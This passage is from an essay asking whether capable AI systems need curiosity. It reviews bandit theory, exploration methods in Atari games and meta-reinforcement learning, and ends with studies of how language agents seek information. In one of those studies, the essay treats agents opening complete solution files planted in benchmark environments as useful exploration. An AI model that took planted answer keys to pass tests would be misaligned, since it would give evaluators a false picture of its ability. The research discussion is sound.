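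The condition about long life received less support. When the training ignored all rewards after the current round, the model did about as well with the slot machines as before. Its choices were scattered at first and settled as results came in, which was enough to find good machines without weighing later rewards. In a small grid where it had to find a path to a goal, the same change lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts inferred exploration mainly from the rewards. They also trained the model on records of random play, so random choices had already supplied much of the exploration.

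A system can sometimes get enough information from its ordinary work without seeking more. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani and Bayati (2017) study choices such as which of two treatments to give each new patient. A greedy rule always gives the treatment that currently looks best for that patient and never experiments. If the patients differ enough, each treatment will look best for some of them, so the rule collects results on both. Bastani and Bayati prove that with two options and sufficiently varied cases, the greedy rule is rate-optimal, meaning its losses grow no faster than the best possible method's, apart from a constant factor.

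Suppose instead that the safe option pays only 0.3 in the third round and the player knows this beforehand. If she cares only about that round, she will switch to the untried option, which pays 0.4 on average, and will learn whether it is good without meaning to. If the safe option always pays 0.5, she has no such reason to switch. Premise 3 is therefore weakest for systems whose routine work is varied, and strongest for those whose success at a routine keeps them from learning what they need to know.

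### A thousand copies

A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's skill into its brain. Branwen points out that a robot cat would not need this practice, since its makers could copy trained weights into every new body. The robots could also share their experiences directly, so each would need to find out much less for itself.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the player face the same two options and share their results after each round. If every copy tries the unknown option in the first round, each earns 6.70 on average. If only one does, that copy still averages 6.70, while each of the other 999 earns

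$$0.4 \times (0.5 + 9 \times 1) + 0.6 \times (10 \times 0.5) = 6.80$$

The average over all the copies is then about 6.80. One tester is better than 1,000, and the other copies can be competent without ever trying anything uncertain.

The difference is small because a trial loses few points in this game. The effect is clearer when a trial can do more damage. If a bad option does 20 points of damage the first time anyone tries it, a player on her own should skip the trial, because it would lower her average total from 5.0 to −5.3. A group of 1,000 with one tester would still average 6.79. Sharing therefore reduces the number of trials each copy has to make, and it also makes some trials worthwhile that would not be for a single player.

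The group also needs a way to pick the tester. If all the copies have the same information and follow the same rule, they will either all try the option or all avoid it. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) argue that to explore together efficiently, agents must respond to each other's results, stick with experiments that take several steps, and divide the work among themselves. They show that neither of two standard methods meets all three requirements.

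One method directs each agent to whatever has the best plausible outcome, which can send the whole group down the same path. The other has each agent draw a random guess about the environment from the group's shared beliefs before every step, and act as if the guess were true. This spreads the agents out, but they keep changing direction. An agent in a corridor with a prize at one end and a penalty at the other might step left, draw a new guess and step right again, taking a long time to learn anything about either end. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy solve this by giving each agent a random seed that it keeps throughout, so its guess changes only when new data come in.

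Branwen suggests that the best method for a large population might look like the opposite of curiosity. Each agent would act like a fanatic, committed to one theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and a master model would learn from all their results. In the game, the designer could make 400 copies certain that the untried option is good and 600 certain that it is bad, then let them update after the first round. The copies would average 6.76. No copy would try the option in order to learn about it, but the designer would have sought that information by giving them different beliefs.

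In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses benefit from sharing their experience. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced new versions of themselves in pairs, and each could learn from the other's code changes and failures. A comparison method used the same models, but each line of descent learned only from its own history. After both methods had produced about the same number of new agents, the best results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, they were 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without.

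Exploration was still necessary in this experiment, despite sharing. The program that selected parents multiplied each agent's performance by the square root of its novelty, which measured how much its pattern of solved and unsolved tasks differed from those of similar agents. It could therefore favour an unusual agent over a slightly better one. Because the selection procedure already rewarded novelty, individual agents did not need to value it.

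### What records leave out

People have already run an enormous number of trials and recorded many of them. Branwen mentions what must be hundreds of thousands of years of video, some of it showing idiotic stunts, and suggests that humans may explore so much that networks don't need to. This is hard to dispute when a record contains the answer, because a player who can read what happened to somebody else earns the full 7.0 without losing anything on a trial.

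Records cannot include the result of an action that nobody has tried. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, describes exploration as outside the scope of such methods. If the records contain no example of a course of action that leads to high rewards, the learner may have no way to discover it. The tutorial assumes that the records cover what matters, because an algorithm that cannot collect data can do nothing about the gaps.

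Theorists measure how badly records cover a problem with a coefficient. In a common form it is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{best}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $d_{\text{best}}(s,a)$ is how often the best policy would be in situation $s$ and take action $a$, and $d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$ is how often this happens in the records. Suppose the untried option is in fact the good one. If earlier players chose it in one round out of 100, $C$ is 100, and if none of them ever chose it, $C$ is infinite. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, explains that a large coefficient increases the amount of data a learner needs, however simple the problem is otherwise. When the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the recorded behaviour without further assumptions.

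The further assumptions can be reasonable, though. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot cook that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It can probably make one with onions and carrots, although nobody has shown it how. A broadly trained network can fill many gaps like this. Records are not enough when an untried action might have very different results and past experience doesn't indicate which to expect.

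The value of records also depends on who made them and why. People who do a job well usually repeat what works, so their records contain little about the alternatives. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had agents explore simulated environments without any task, then added the rewards for a task to the records and trained new agents on them. With these data, ordinary algorithms matched or outperformed algorithms designed for fixed records. The new agents could learn the task without exploring only because other agents had already explored.

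Records can also teach a system how to seek information. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that a system trained only on records of experiments can learn how to experiment, and then do so when given the chance. Explanations in the training data help. According to the paper, systems that practise experimenting themselves will probably still develop more robust strategies. A network with excellent records might seek more information than one with poor records, because it has learned how.

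David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote in a 2025 essay that the knowledge AI can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They concluded that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience. If they are right, someone or something has to run new trials, but it need not be the system that eventually does the job.

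### Who does the seeking

Premise 3 assumes that a system must find its own information. People find much of it for current networks. If an assistant knows too little about songs, its developers can send a web crawler to collect lyrics, which Jiang and colleagues call offline collection. The Gradient treats inventing benchmarks as part of the same search, since each benchmark reveals something that models cannot yet do. The networks need no curiosity for this, but they depend on people to notice what is missing.

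A training process can also do the exploring for a network. During reinforcement learning, it can try millions of actions in a simulator, including many that would be dangerous or expensive in the real world, and keep only the resulting weights. The finished network may never try anything risky. This works for facts that a simulator can represent and that stay true after training, such as how a robot's arm responds to its motors.

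Many copies of a model can together learn about events that nobody thought to simulate. The software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' interactions with it, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a process that produces a new version every five hours. A mistake in one user's project can therefore improve the model for everyone the same day. But users bring the model the work they want done, which may not be the work it would learn most from. Unless the developers deliberately look for gaps in what the model has learned, those gaps could remain, as with the assistant that shops only on Amazon.

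A copy at the bookkeeper's firm can't learn from any of this that the payment deadline moved yesterday. Records from other firms don't contain the new deadline, simulator training can only show that deadlines sometimes move, and the other copies work elsewhere. Unless somebody at the firm mentions the change, the copy has to ask or check. Premise 3 is true of a system in use when it needs local or recent facts, nobody reliably supplies them, and they are worth what it takes to find them out. Most office jobs require some facts like this, so a system that never sought information could do those jobs well only if the people around it anticipated everything it needed to know.

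## Whether curiosity must be a drive

When a copy of a model checks whether the payment deadline has moved, it is looking for a specific fact for a specific purpose. Premise 4 concerns inquiries that begin without such a purpose, like the bookkeeper's afternoon with old supplier files. She did not suspect a double billing, so she could not have weighed the value of discovering one. According to the argument, people who cannot tell what a piece of information is for cannot work out that it is worth having, so only a liking for finding things out will lead them to it.

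### Calculation in place of delight

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, argue that a mind could seek out new information without taking emotional delight in discovery. It could estimate how useful the information is likely to be, and investigate whenever the expected benefit outweighs the time and resources required. They think curiosity serves this purpose in people, but that other mechanisms could serve it too.

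Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case in which curiosity seems to succeed where calculation would not. Someone notices a discoloured patch of ground but has no reason to think it matters. If she is curious, she might dig there anyway and find buried treasure. They answer that her instincts already contain a rough estimate of how useful it is to investigate. People get very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch, and not at all curious about whether their hands are still attached in the morning, because those levels of interest helped their ancestors. Another kind of mind could look at past cases in which idle investigation turned out well, and learn that information can become valuable for reasons nobody could foresee. It could then seek such information without any feeling, investigating every squawk but digging up odd patches only when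 that takes little effort.

Suppose one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 100 hours of work. An odd patch is then worth half an hour on average, so the mind should dig if digging takes fifteen minutes and walk on if it takes an hour. All it needs to know about this particular patch is that it looks odd. The bookkeeper could reason the same way about old files if she knew how often reading them had been useful before. Premise 4 is plausible partly because people easily confuse not knowing what a fact will be useful for with not knowing whether facts of that kind tend to be useful.

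Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a capable AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with calculation. A drive wastes effort on things like useless puzzle games and can miss what matters. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and the far more useful physics of lightning often bores students today. A chess player who became sentimentally attached to her pawns would probably play worse than one who protected them only when it helped her win.

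They do not think this replacement is certain. In a footnote, they allow that an AI whose early training rewarded random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They are more confident that these would not closely resemble human curiosity. That difference matters for their book, which is about whether AIs will share human values, but premise 4 requires only some form of curiosity, and an alien form would satisfy it.

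A drive and a calculated habit can produce the same behaviour for years, but they can lead to different behaviour once a kind of inquiry stops being useful. Suppose a bookkeeper reads her firm's files, which helps her catch duplicate bills, and the firm then buys software that rejects duplicates. If the files have no other use, a bookkeeper who read them because it was useful will stop, while one who likes reading them may carry on.

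### What calculation needs

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that nobody can do the calculation exactly. The value-of-information formula requires considering every possible observation and the best action after each. For a player with two options, that takes one line of arithmetic. But a bookkeeper with 30 old files could read any of $2^{30}$ combinations of them, more than a billion. She cannot value each file separately and add up the results. If the first bill for a delivery is in one file and the second is in another, she learns nothing from either file alone, but reading both shows her that the supplier charged twice.

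Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require an exact calculation. They point out that a mind with the general concept could rely on broad patterns in what turns out to be useful. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the two sides more similar, because a rule like "look into odd things when it takes little effort" and a drive that makes odd things attractive are both crude approximations to the value of information. The drive takes less effort to use, because it requires no estimate of what an answer might be worth. Which approximation works better depends on the situation.

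Another reply comes from a commenter on Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, who grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour but asks how it would gain that ability. Someone has to dig up several hundred odd patches of ground before anyone can know that one in 200 hides something. An untrained network has no such experience and no ability to reason about it, so something else must make it explore. The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because a drive adds to the reward signal and lets a system improve through free play.

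A curiosity drive could start the process, but so could acting at random or learning from records of what others have done. Researchers compared several of these methods in a video game that most early learning programs could not play.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of ladders, enemies and locked doors. The first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play many other Atari games from the screen and the score, scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists scores of 42 and 67 for two later methods.

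Until the program finds the key, every attempt scores 0, so reinforcement learning has no success to build on. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program pressing buttons at random still finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. They conclude that the early programs did not necessarily fail for lack of exploration, since they also learned too little from their rare successes. Later programs reached about 2,500 points with no special method of exploring.

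Researchers got further by adding an intrinsic reward. The simplest kind pays the agent for reaching a situation $s$ that it has seldom been in:

$$i(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of visits so far, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The exact same screen rarely appears twice in a video game, so a practical version has to use similar screens to estimate how familiar a new one is. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports an average score of 3,439 with such a reward after 100 million frames.

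Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, paid the agent for prediction errors instead. An agent that has to predict every dot on the screen can spend forever watching leaves move in the wind, so they first trained a network to look at two successive screens and work out which action the agent had taken between them. This teaches the network to represent what the agent's actions affect and gives it no reason to represent the leaves. A second network then predicts the next representation, and the reward is its error:

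$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the representation of the next screen, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction, and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional maze and in *Super Mario Bros*, where the agent crossed much of the first level without receiving any reward from the game. Knight (2017) reported in *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI* that the agent also learned to avoid dying, because death cut its exploration short. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake told Knight that he was impressed but called this "a very egocentric form of curiosity", since the agent's curiosity was limited to things connected with its own actions, while people want to know about much else.

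Burda and colleagues tried a similar prediction reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it made the agent worse. In their tests, the game sometimes repeated the previous button press at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could never be sure whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The agent went back and forth across the boundary, collecting a reward for each surprise, which is an example of the noisy TV problem. It scored 400, while a similar agent with no curiosity reward scored 2,497.

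Their own method, random network distillation, gives the agent something to predict that involves no luck. A network $f$ with random, fixed weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The reward is again the error:

$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar screens $x$ and shrinks as they become familiar, so crossing back and forth between two rooms soon earns almost no reward, even if each crossing is unpredictable. With this reward, the agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Even agents that were not rewarded for game points found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. They still collected points along the way because they needed keys to open doors to new rooms.

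The same reward made little difference in some other games. In *Solaris*, the agent did slightly worse than one without it, and in *Pitfall!* neither agent found any positive reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, once the agent had all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed interesting because the agent had rarely survived them. One would expect this from a drive, which can keep an agent busy when there is nothing more to gain.

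The drive also did not replace planning. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors gives points immediately, and the agent's curiosity was not strong enough to outweigh those points. It saved the keys only rarely, by accident. A player who could calculate the keys' later value would have had a reason to save them.

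### Returning before exploring

The next large advance did not use a curiosity reward. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier agents failed because they lost track of promising places, or because their random actions kept them from returning to them. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. Screens that look alike when shrunk to a coarse image count as the same situation. Go-Explore picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. After this search, a separate training stage uses the best routes as demonstrations to teach a network to play well even when the game is slightly unpredictable.

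Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. When Ecoffet and colleagues specified which facts mattered, such as the room number and the keys the player held, it averaged 1,731,645, more than the human record of 1.2 million. The table lists these scores in order. It shows their history but isn't a fair comparison, because the programs had different amounts of training and help.

| Player | Reward or method for exploring | Average score |
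|---|---|---|
| DQN | None beyond random actions | 0 |
| Agent of Burda and colleagues | Error in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| Agent of Burda and colleagues | None | 2,497 |
| DQN with visit counts | Bonus for rarely seen screens | 3,439 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | Bonus for unfamiliar screens | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Archive and random actions | 43,791 |
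| Go-Explore with facts about the game | Archive and random actions | 1,731,645 |

An experiment with a simulated robot allowed a more direct comparison. The robot had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do this, and networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent with a novelty reward based on the same description of the robot's situation never received the task reward, even after 50 times as much experience. It earned its novelty reward for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

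Go-Explore shows that a system can explore very well without being rewarded for discoveries. But its designers still built in a preference for novelty, by writing a rule that saves every new situation and tries to build on it. The system also benefits from being able to return instantly to any earlier moment, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real workplace. Ecoffet and colleagues built another version that has to find its own way back.

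### Exploration learned from the task

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Branwen's view that training produces curiosity only where curiosity increases reward applies this idea. It implies that developers do not have to build in a separate motive for exploring.

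The hypothesis counts against having to install a drive, but even if it is true, training could still produce one. Evolution selected for reproduction, and it produced animals that enjoy finding things out. Something similar can happen in software. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes work by Alet and colleagues in which one program searched for curiosity rewards that would help other programs learn, and found some that worked across very different tasks.

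The usual way to learn exploration from reward is meta-reinforcement learning. The agent trains on many related tasks and attempts each one several times, with a record of its earlier attempts. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to a child playing repeated rounds of hide-and-seek, who looks in unfamiliar places only because what she finds out may help her catch more people in later rounds. Their own model learned to explore slot machines this way.

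Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model got up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it wrote down what had gone wrong and what to try next, and read this before starting again. Ordinary training gives the actions in an attempt credit only for the reward in that attempt. Here they also got credit for rewards in later ones:

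$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward that follows step $t$ within attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $m$, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma$ was usually 0.6. If a success is worth 1, a failed first attempt receives 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds, or 0.36 when only the third does. With ordinary training it would receive nothing. The reward has no term for novelty or surprise.

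The table compares this with the best ordinary training method in the study. It gives the percentage of tasks the model solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
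| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper and online shopping, the new training made the first attempt worse and later ones much better, as one would expect from a model that gives up some immediate success to gain information. The training also helped with unfamiliar tasks. After practising four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation, models with the new training succeeded 81.0% of the time on one new kind and 50.2% on another, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for models with ordinary training.

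Some of this improvement may not come from exploration. Each attempt at Minesweeper starts from the same board, so a model that hits a mine learns where one mine is even if it was not exploring. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is visible and nothing is hidden, so the gain must come from correcting mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also found that their model's behavior was more varied than that of the ordinarily trained model, but the untrained model varied most and performed worst. The results show that task reward can teach a model to make good use of several attempts, but the study never tested the model where looking for information no longer helped, so it is unclear whether the model also acquired a drive to seek information.

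### When exploring costs reward

Learning to explore from reward can fail for a reason that the two-option game makes clear. Over ten rounds, one trial of the unknown option followed by the better of the two averages 6.7, against 5 for always playing safe. But suppose the player is still learning, and takes the better option in only a share $c$ of the nine rounds after the trial. Her average is then

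$$2.2 + 4.5c$$

which exceeds 5 only if $c$ is above 0.62. A beginner who chooses at random after the trial has $c = 0.5$ and averages 4.45. Training will therefore teach her to stop making trials, and without them she never gets to practise using what they reveal.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) reports this failure in the leading methods of the time. In one test, the agent had 100 pulls on a machine with several levers. The first lever always gave 0.5 points. The others gave 0 on average, but the best of them usually gave more than the first. In four of five training runs, a standard method called RL² learned to pull only the first lever and earned 50 points. Thompson sampling, a much older, hand-designed strategy, averaged 123.3. When Norman and Clune lowered the first lever's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and did well.

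The same behaviour appeared in a more complex setting, a maze with three places that each had a 30% chance of being good. A good place gave a reward of 1 and a bad one gave −1, and only the first place the agent entered in an episode counted. The agent could see the places but not which were good. A first visit therefore gave −0.4 on average, but a good place stayed good, so the agent could gain by returning to it in later episodes. RL² and another method learned to spin on the spot and scored 0. A third method, HyperX, adds a reward for novelty early in training and gradually removes it. It averaged only 0.07, so the temporary curiosity reward helped little.

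Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to earn as much reward as possible from what the agent already knows. The other explores and is trained according to how much the first policy earns afterwards, so its own losses do not count against it. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to earning reward. It averaged 127.7 with the levers and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64.

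*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had already pointed out that training a single policy on the final reward can in principle produce the best possible exploration but is hard in practice. The simple claim that reward is enough leaves out this difficulty. In these tests, the reward for the whole series of episodes favoured exploration, yet the standard methods learned to avoid it. Exploration needed its own training signal, but that signal did not have to be curiosity. The exploring policy in First-Explore gets credit only for information that another policy can use, so it is closer to a learned estimate of the value of information than to a drive to discover.

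The estimate is imperfect because the exploring policy gets credit only for what the agent earns in the next earning episode. It would get none for opening the first of two files that together reveal a double billing. Norman and Clune also warn that ignoring losses can be dangerous outside a simulator. A robot cook trying out a recipe might damage the kitchen, because penalties hardly affect its exploring policy.

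A pretrained language model is probably less likely to fall into this trap, since it can make some use of feedback before reinforcement learning begins. A failed attempt also did little more than delay Qwen3-4B. An agent that starts from scratch or faces expensive trials is not guaranteed either advantage. Norman and Clune expect that, with enough computing power and a well-chosen series of tasks, their method could develop "an analogue of curiosity".

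### No drive is best everywhere

Designers who want to build in a drive still have to choose one. *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compared six. Four rewarded agents for novelty, surprise, information gain, or reaching situations that offered many predictable options. The fifth combined surprise with varied behaviour, and the sixth combined novelty with a preference for places that are hard to reach. The agents explored artificial worlds of 100 locations, which the researchers could alter in specific ways. In some worlds, for example, many paths led into one room that was hard to leave.

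The agents' ranking depended on the layout of the world. When the locations formed a single line, with many paths leading back to one small room, agents that looked for novelty were among the best at finding every location. When the same number of locations branched like a tree, these agents were among the worst, because they sometimes chose a path to a rarely visited place over a path they had never tried, and so missed whole branches. Agents that looked for surprise spent much of their time in any room where their actions had random results.

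The ranking also changed with the purpose of exploring. Gruaz and colleagues introduced a reward in three ways. Agents that sought information gain did best when the reward was there from the start. They also did best when it appeared later and the researchers told them where, because they had learned the most accurate map. But when it appeared later unannounced, agents that sought novelty usually found it sooner, because they kept returning to places they had not visited for a while.

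This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. A drive that suits one world can be a handicap in another, and a mind that understood its situation could change its approach when the situation changed. However, a simple mixture did nearly as well as the best of the six drives in almost every case:

$$R = \alpha \times \text{information gain} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{novelty}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 0.75, the mixture performed nearly as well as the best drive across 135 types of world, and occasionally beat it. This is good evidence that a fixed drive can be an adequate approximation when nobody knows in advance what the world is like. But the study compared the drives only with each other, not with an agent that calculated the value of information. The agents also had perfect memories and planned efficiently, so the results provide little evidence about how much memory and computation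 such a drive would need in a more limited system.

### Which version of premise 4 survives

If "some form of curiosity" means a drive, premise 4 is false as a general requirement. Agents can learn to explore from task reward alone when exploring means giving up little reward. Agents trained with First-Explore learned to explore even when it meant giving up a lot of it, without any reward for discovery itself. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one curiosity reward made the agent perform worse than it did without one.

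A weaker version is easier to defend. To do well in unfamiliar domains, a system must sometimes investigate questions before it knows how the answers will be useful. This goes beyond premise 3, which a system could satisfy by asking only questions whose use it already understands. The motive can be a drive, a habit that training produced because it helped, or an estimate of how often such inquiries prove useful.

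The commenter's question about how a system gets started is still relevant to how systems become competent. Until a system has enough experience to estimate what is worth investigating, its exploration needs another source. A built-in drive may often be the most convenient source, but random actions, human records and a well-designed training procedure can also work. Once the system has that experience, it no longer needs the drive. An accounts assistant that reads old supplier files whenever it has nothing urgent to do, because such reading has been useful before, meets the weaker requirement whether or not it enjoys reading them.

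## How well current networks seek information

Researchers have tested how readily current models investigate things on their own by leaving useful files where agents would come across them, offering models options with unknown payoffs, letting them choose their own goals, and counting the questions chatbots ask. The conclusions depend partly on how one defines curiosity.

### A strict standard

In November, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) set out a demanding standard for language agents, with four conditions that each have a behavioural test. Co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning progress as a reward in 1991.

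| What the agent must do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predict how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before an action and compare it with the result |
| Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | See whether its errors shrink more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
| Choose actions partly for how much they will improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value for the task, and see whether it prefers the more informative one and loses this preference when researchers remove the signal that rewards learning |
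| Keep the improvement after its context is gone | Clear the context, with and without its stored notes; its accuracy should survive only if the notes do |

A fifth condition applies to open-ended work, in which the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate. It has no test yet.

Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate their standard for curiosity with two agents that study a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failed experiments to its context. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for the experiments it could run, picks the experiment it expects to learn the most from, and uses the result to choose the next one. Only the second meets the standard. They think current language agents resemble the first and "explore stochastically", drawing varied outputs from a network that stays the same.

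One criticism of current training methods is that the label "curiosity" can be misleading. For example, one method gives a model a "curiosity" bonus for writing answers that the model considered improbable. The bonus makes the answers more varied, but it teaches the model nothing about how the world responds to its actions.

A model's predictions improve as its context fills up, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning could meet the first two conditions, but argue that it fails the other two. It does not by itself make an agent choose actions for what they will reveal, and the improvement is lost when the context is gone.

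The point about memory applies more to a bare model than to an agent with a good harness. The agents that got better at *Earthborne Rangers* over ten games did it by using summaries and notes that outlasted the context, although nobody measured whether their predictions improved. Amayuelas and colleagues also describe WorldLLM, a system that meets all four conditions without changing its weights. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation, and uses their prediction errors to decide what to do next.

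It is harder to judge whether agents choose actions in order to learn. Outsiders usually can't see why a commercial model picks an action, and Amayuelas and colleagues say the right conclusion for such systems is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than that the agents are not curious. An agent could also be excellent at seeking information and still fail their test. If it investigates only when it expects to use the answer, it already counts the information in an action's value for the task, so it has no reason to prefer the more informative of two actions with equal value. The third condition therefore describes something close to a curiosity drive.

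### Solutions left in plain sight

A simpler test is whether agents follow up on useful things they happen to see. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. They left a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory on Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs by typing commands into a computer, and on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and calendars through simulated apps, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

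They then counted the runs in which the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and the runs in which the agent opened or ran it. The ranges below cover three models, and both columns give shares of all runs.

| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

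The gap was widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, encountered the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

The agents could have completed many more tasks by looking at the planted file. gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the file, 55.9% with it present, and 81.7% when the instructions told it to find and run the file. Opening a file takes one command, and even an agent that thought the file had only a one in ten chance of containing a working solution could expect to gain almost four percentage points by opening it.

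To find out why agents left the solution alone, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7, one of the models in the study, read what it and gpt-oss-120b had written in the three turns after each sighting. Most often, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, along with Gmail and Spotify, and went straight on to look for the phone's contacts. GLM-4.7 found no case on any benchmark where an agent suspected a trap. Few agents said they preferred their own approach; the highest share was 4.9%, for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

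gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the file in 95% of runs when the instructions told it to, so lack of ability doesn't explain the result. Its use of the file also rose, from 37% to 53%, when a message asked it on first seeing the file to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant.

Reluctance to use a supplied answer is harder to rule out. Training may have taught the models to leave answer keys alone, and that habit might not show up in what they write. But gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned for longer, which would be odd if it was avoiding the file on purpose. It also made little difference to present the solution as a README file with comments explaining each step, which looks less like an answer key. The agent opened that file in 37.5% of runs. Reluctance remains a plausible explanation for AppWorld, where use stayed near zero however long the model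 reasoned, and some users would want an agent to behave that way. A cleaner test would use clues that help without giving the answer, such as a note about a bug in a tool the task requires.

The agent's setup mattered a lot. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting, 28% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. This was partly because it found the file more often, but it also became more likely to use the solution once it had seen the file, doing so in 46% of those runs at the highest setting, up from 18% at the lowest.

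Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-bench Verified, agents given a file-editing tool as well as the command line solved more tasks, but gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing at once instead of looking around first, as agents without one have to.

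Instructions to explore first and investigate every file raised the use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. They also raised success on the ordinary version of the benchmark, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

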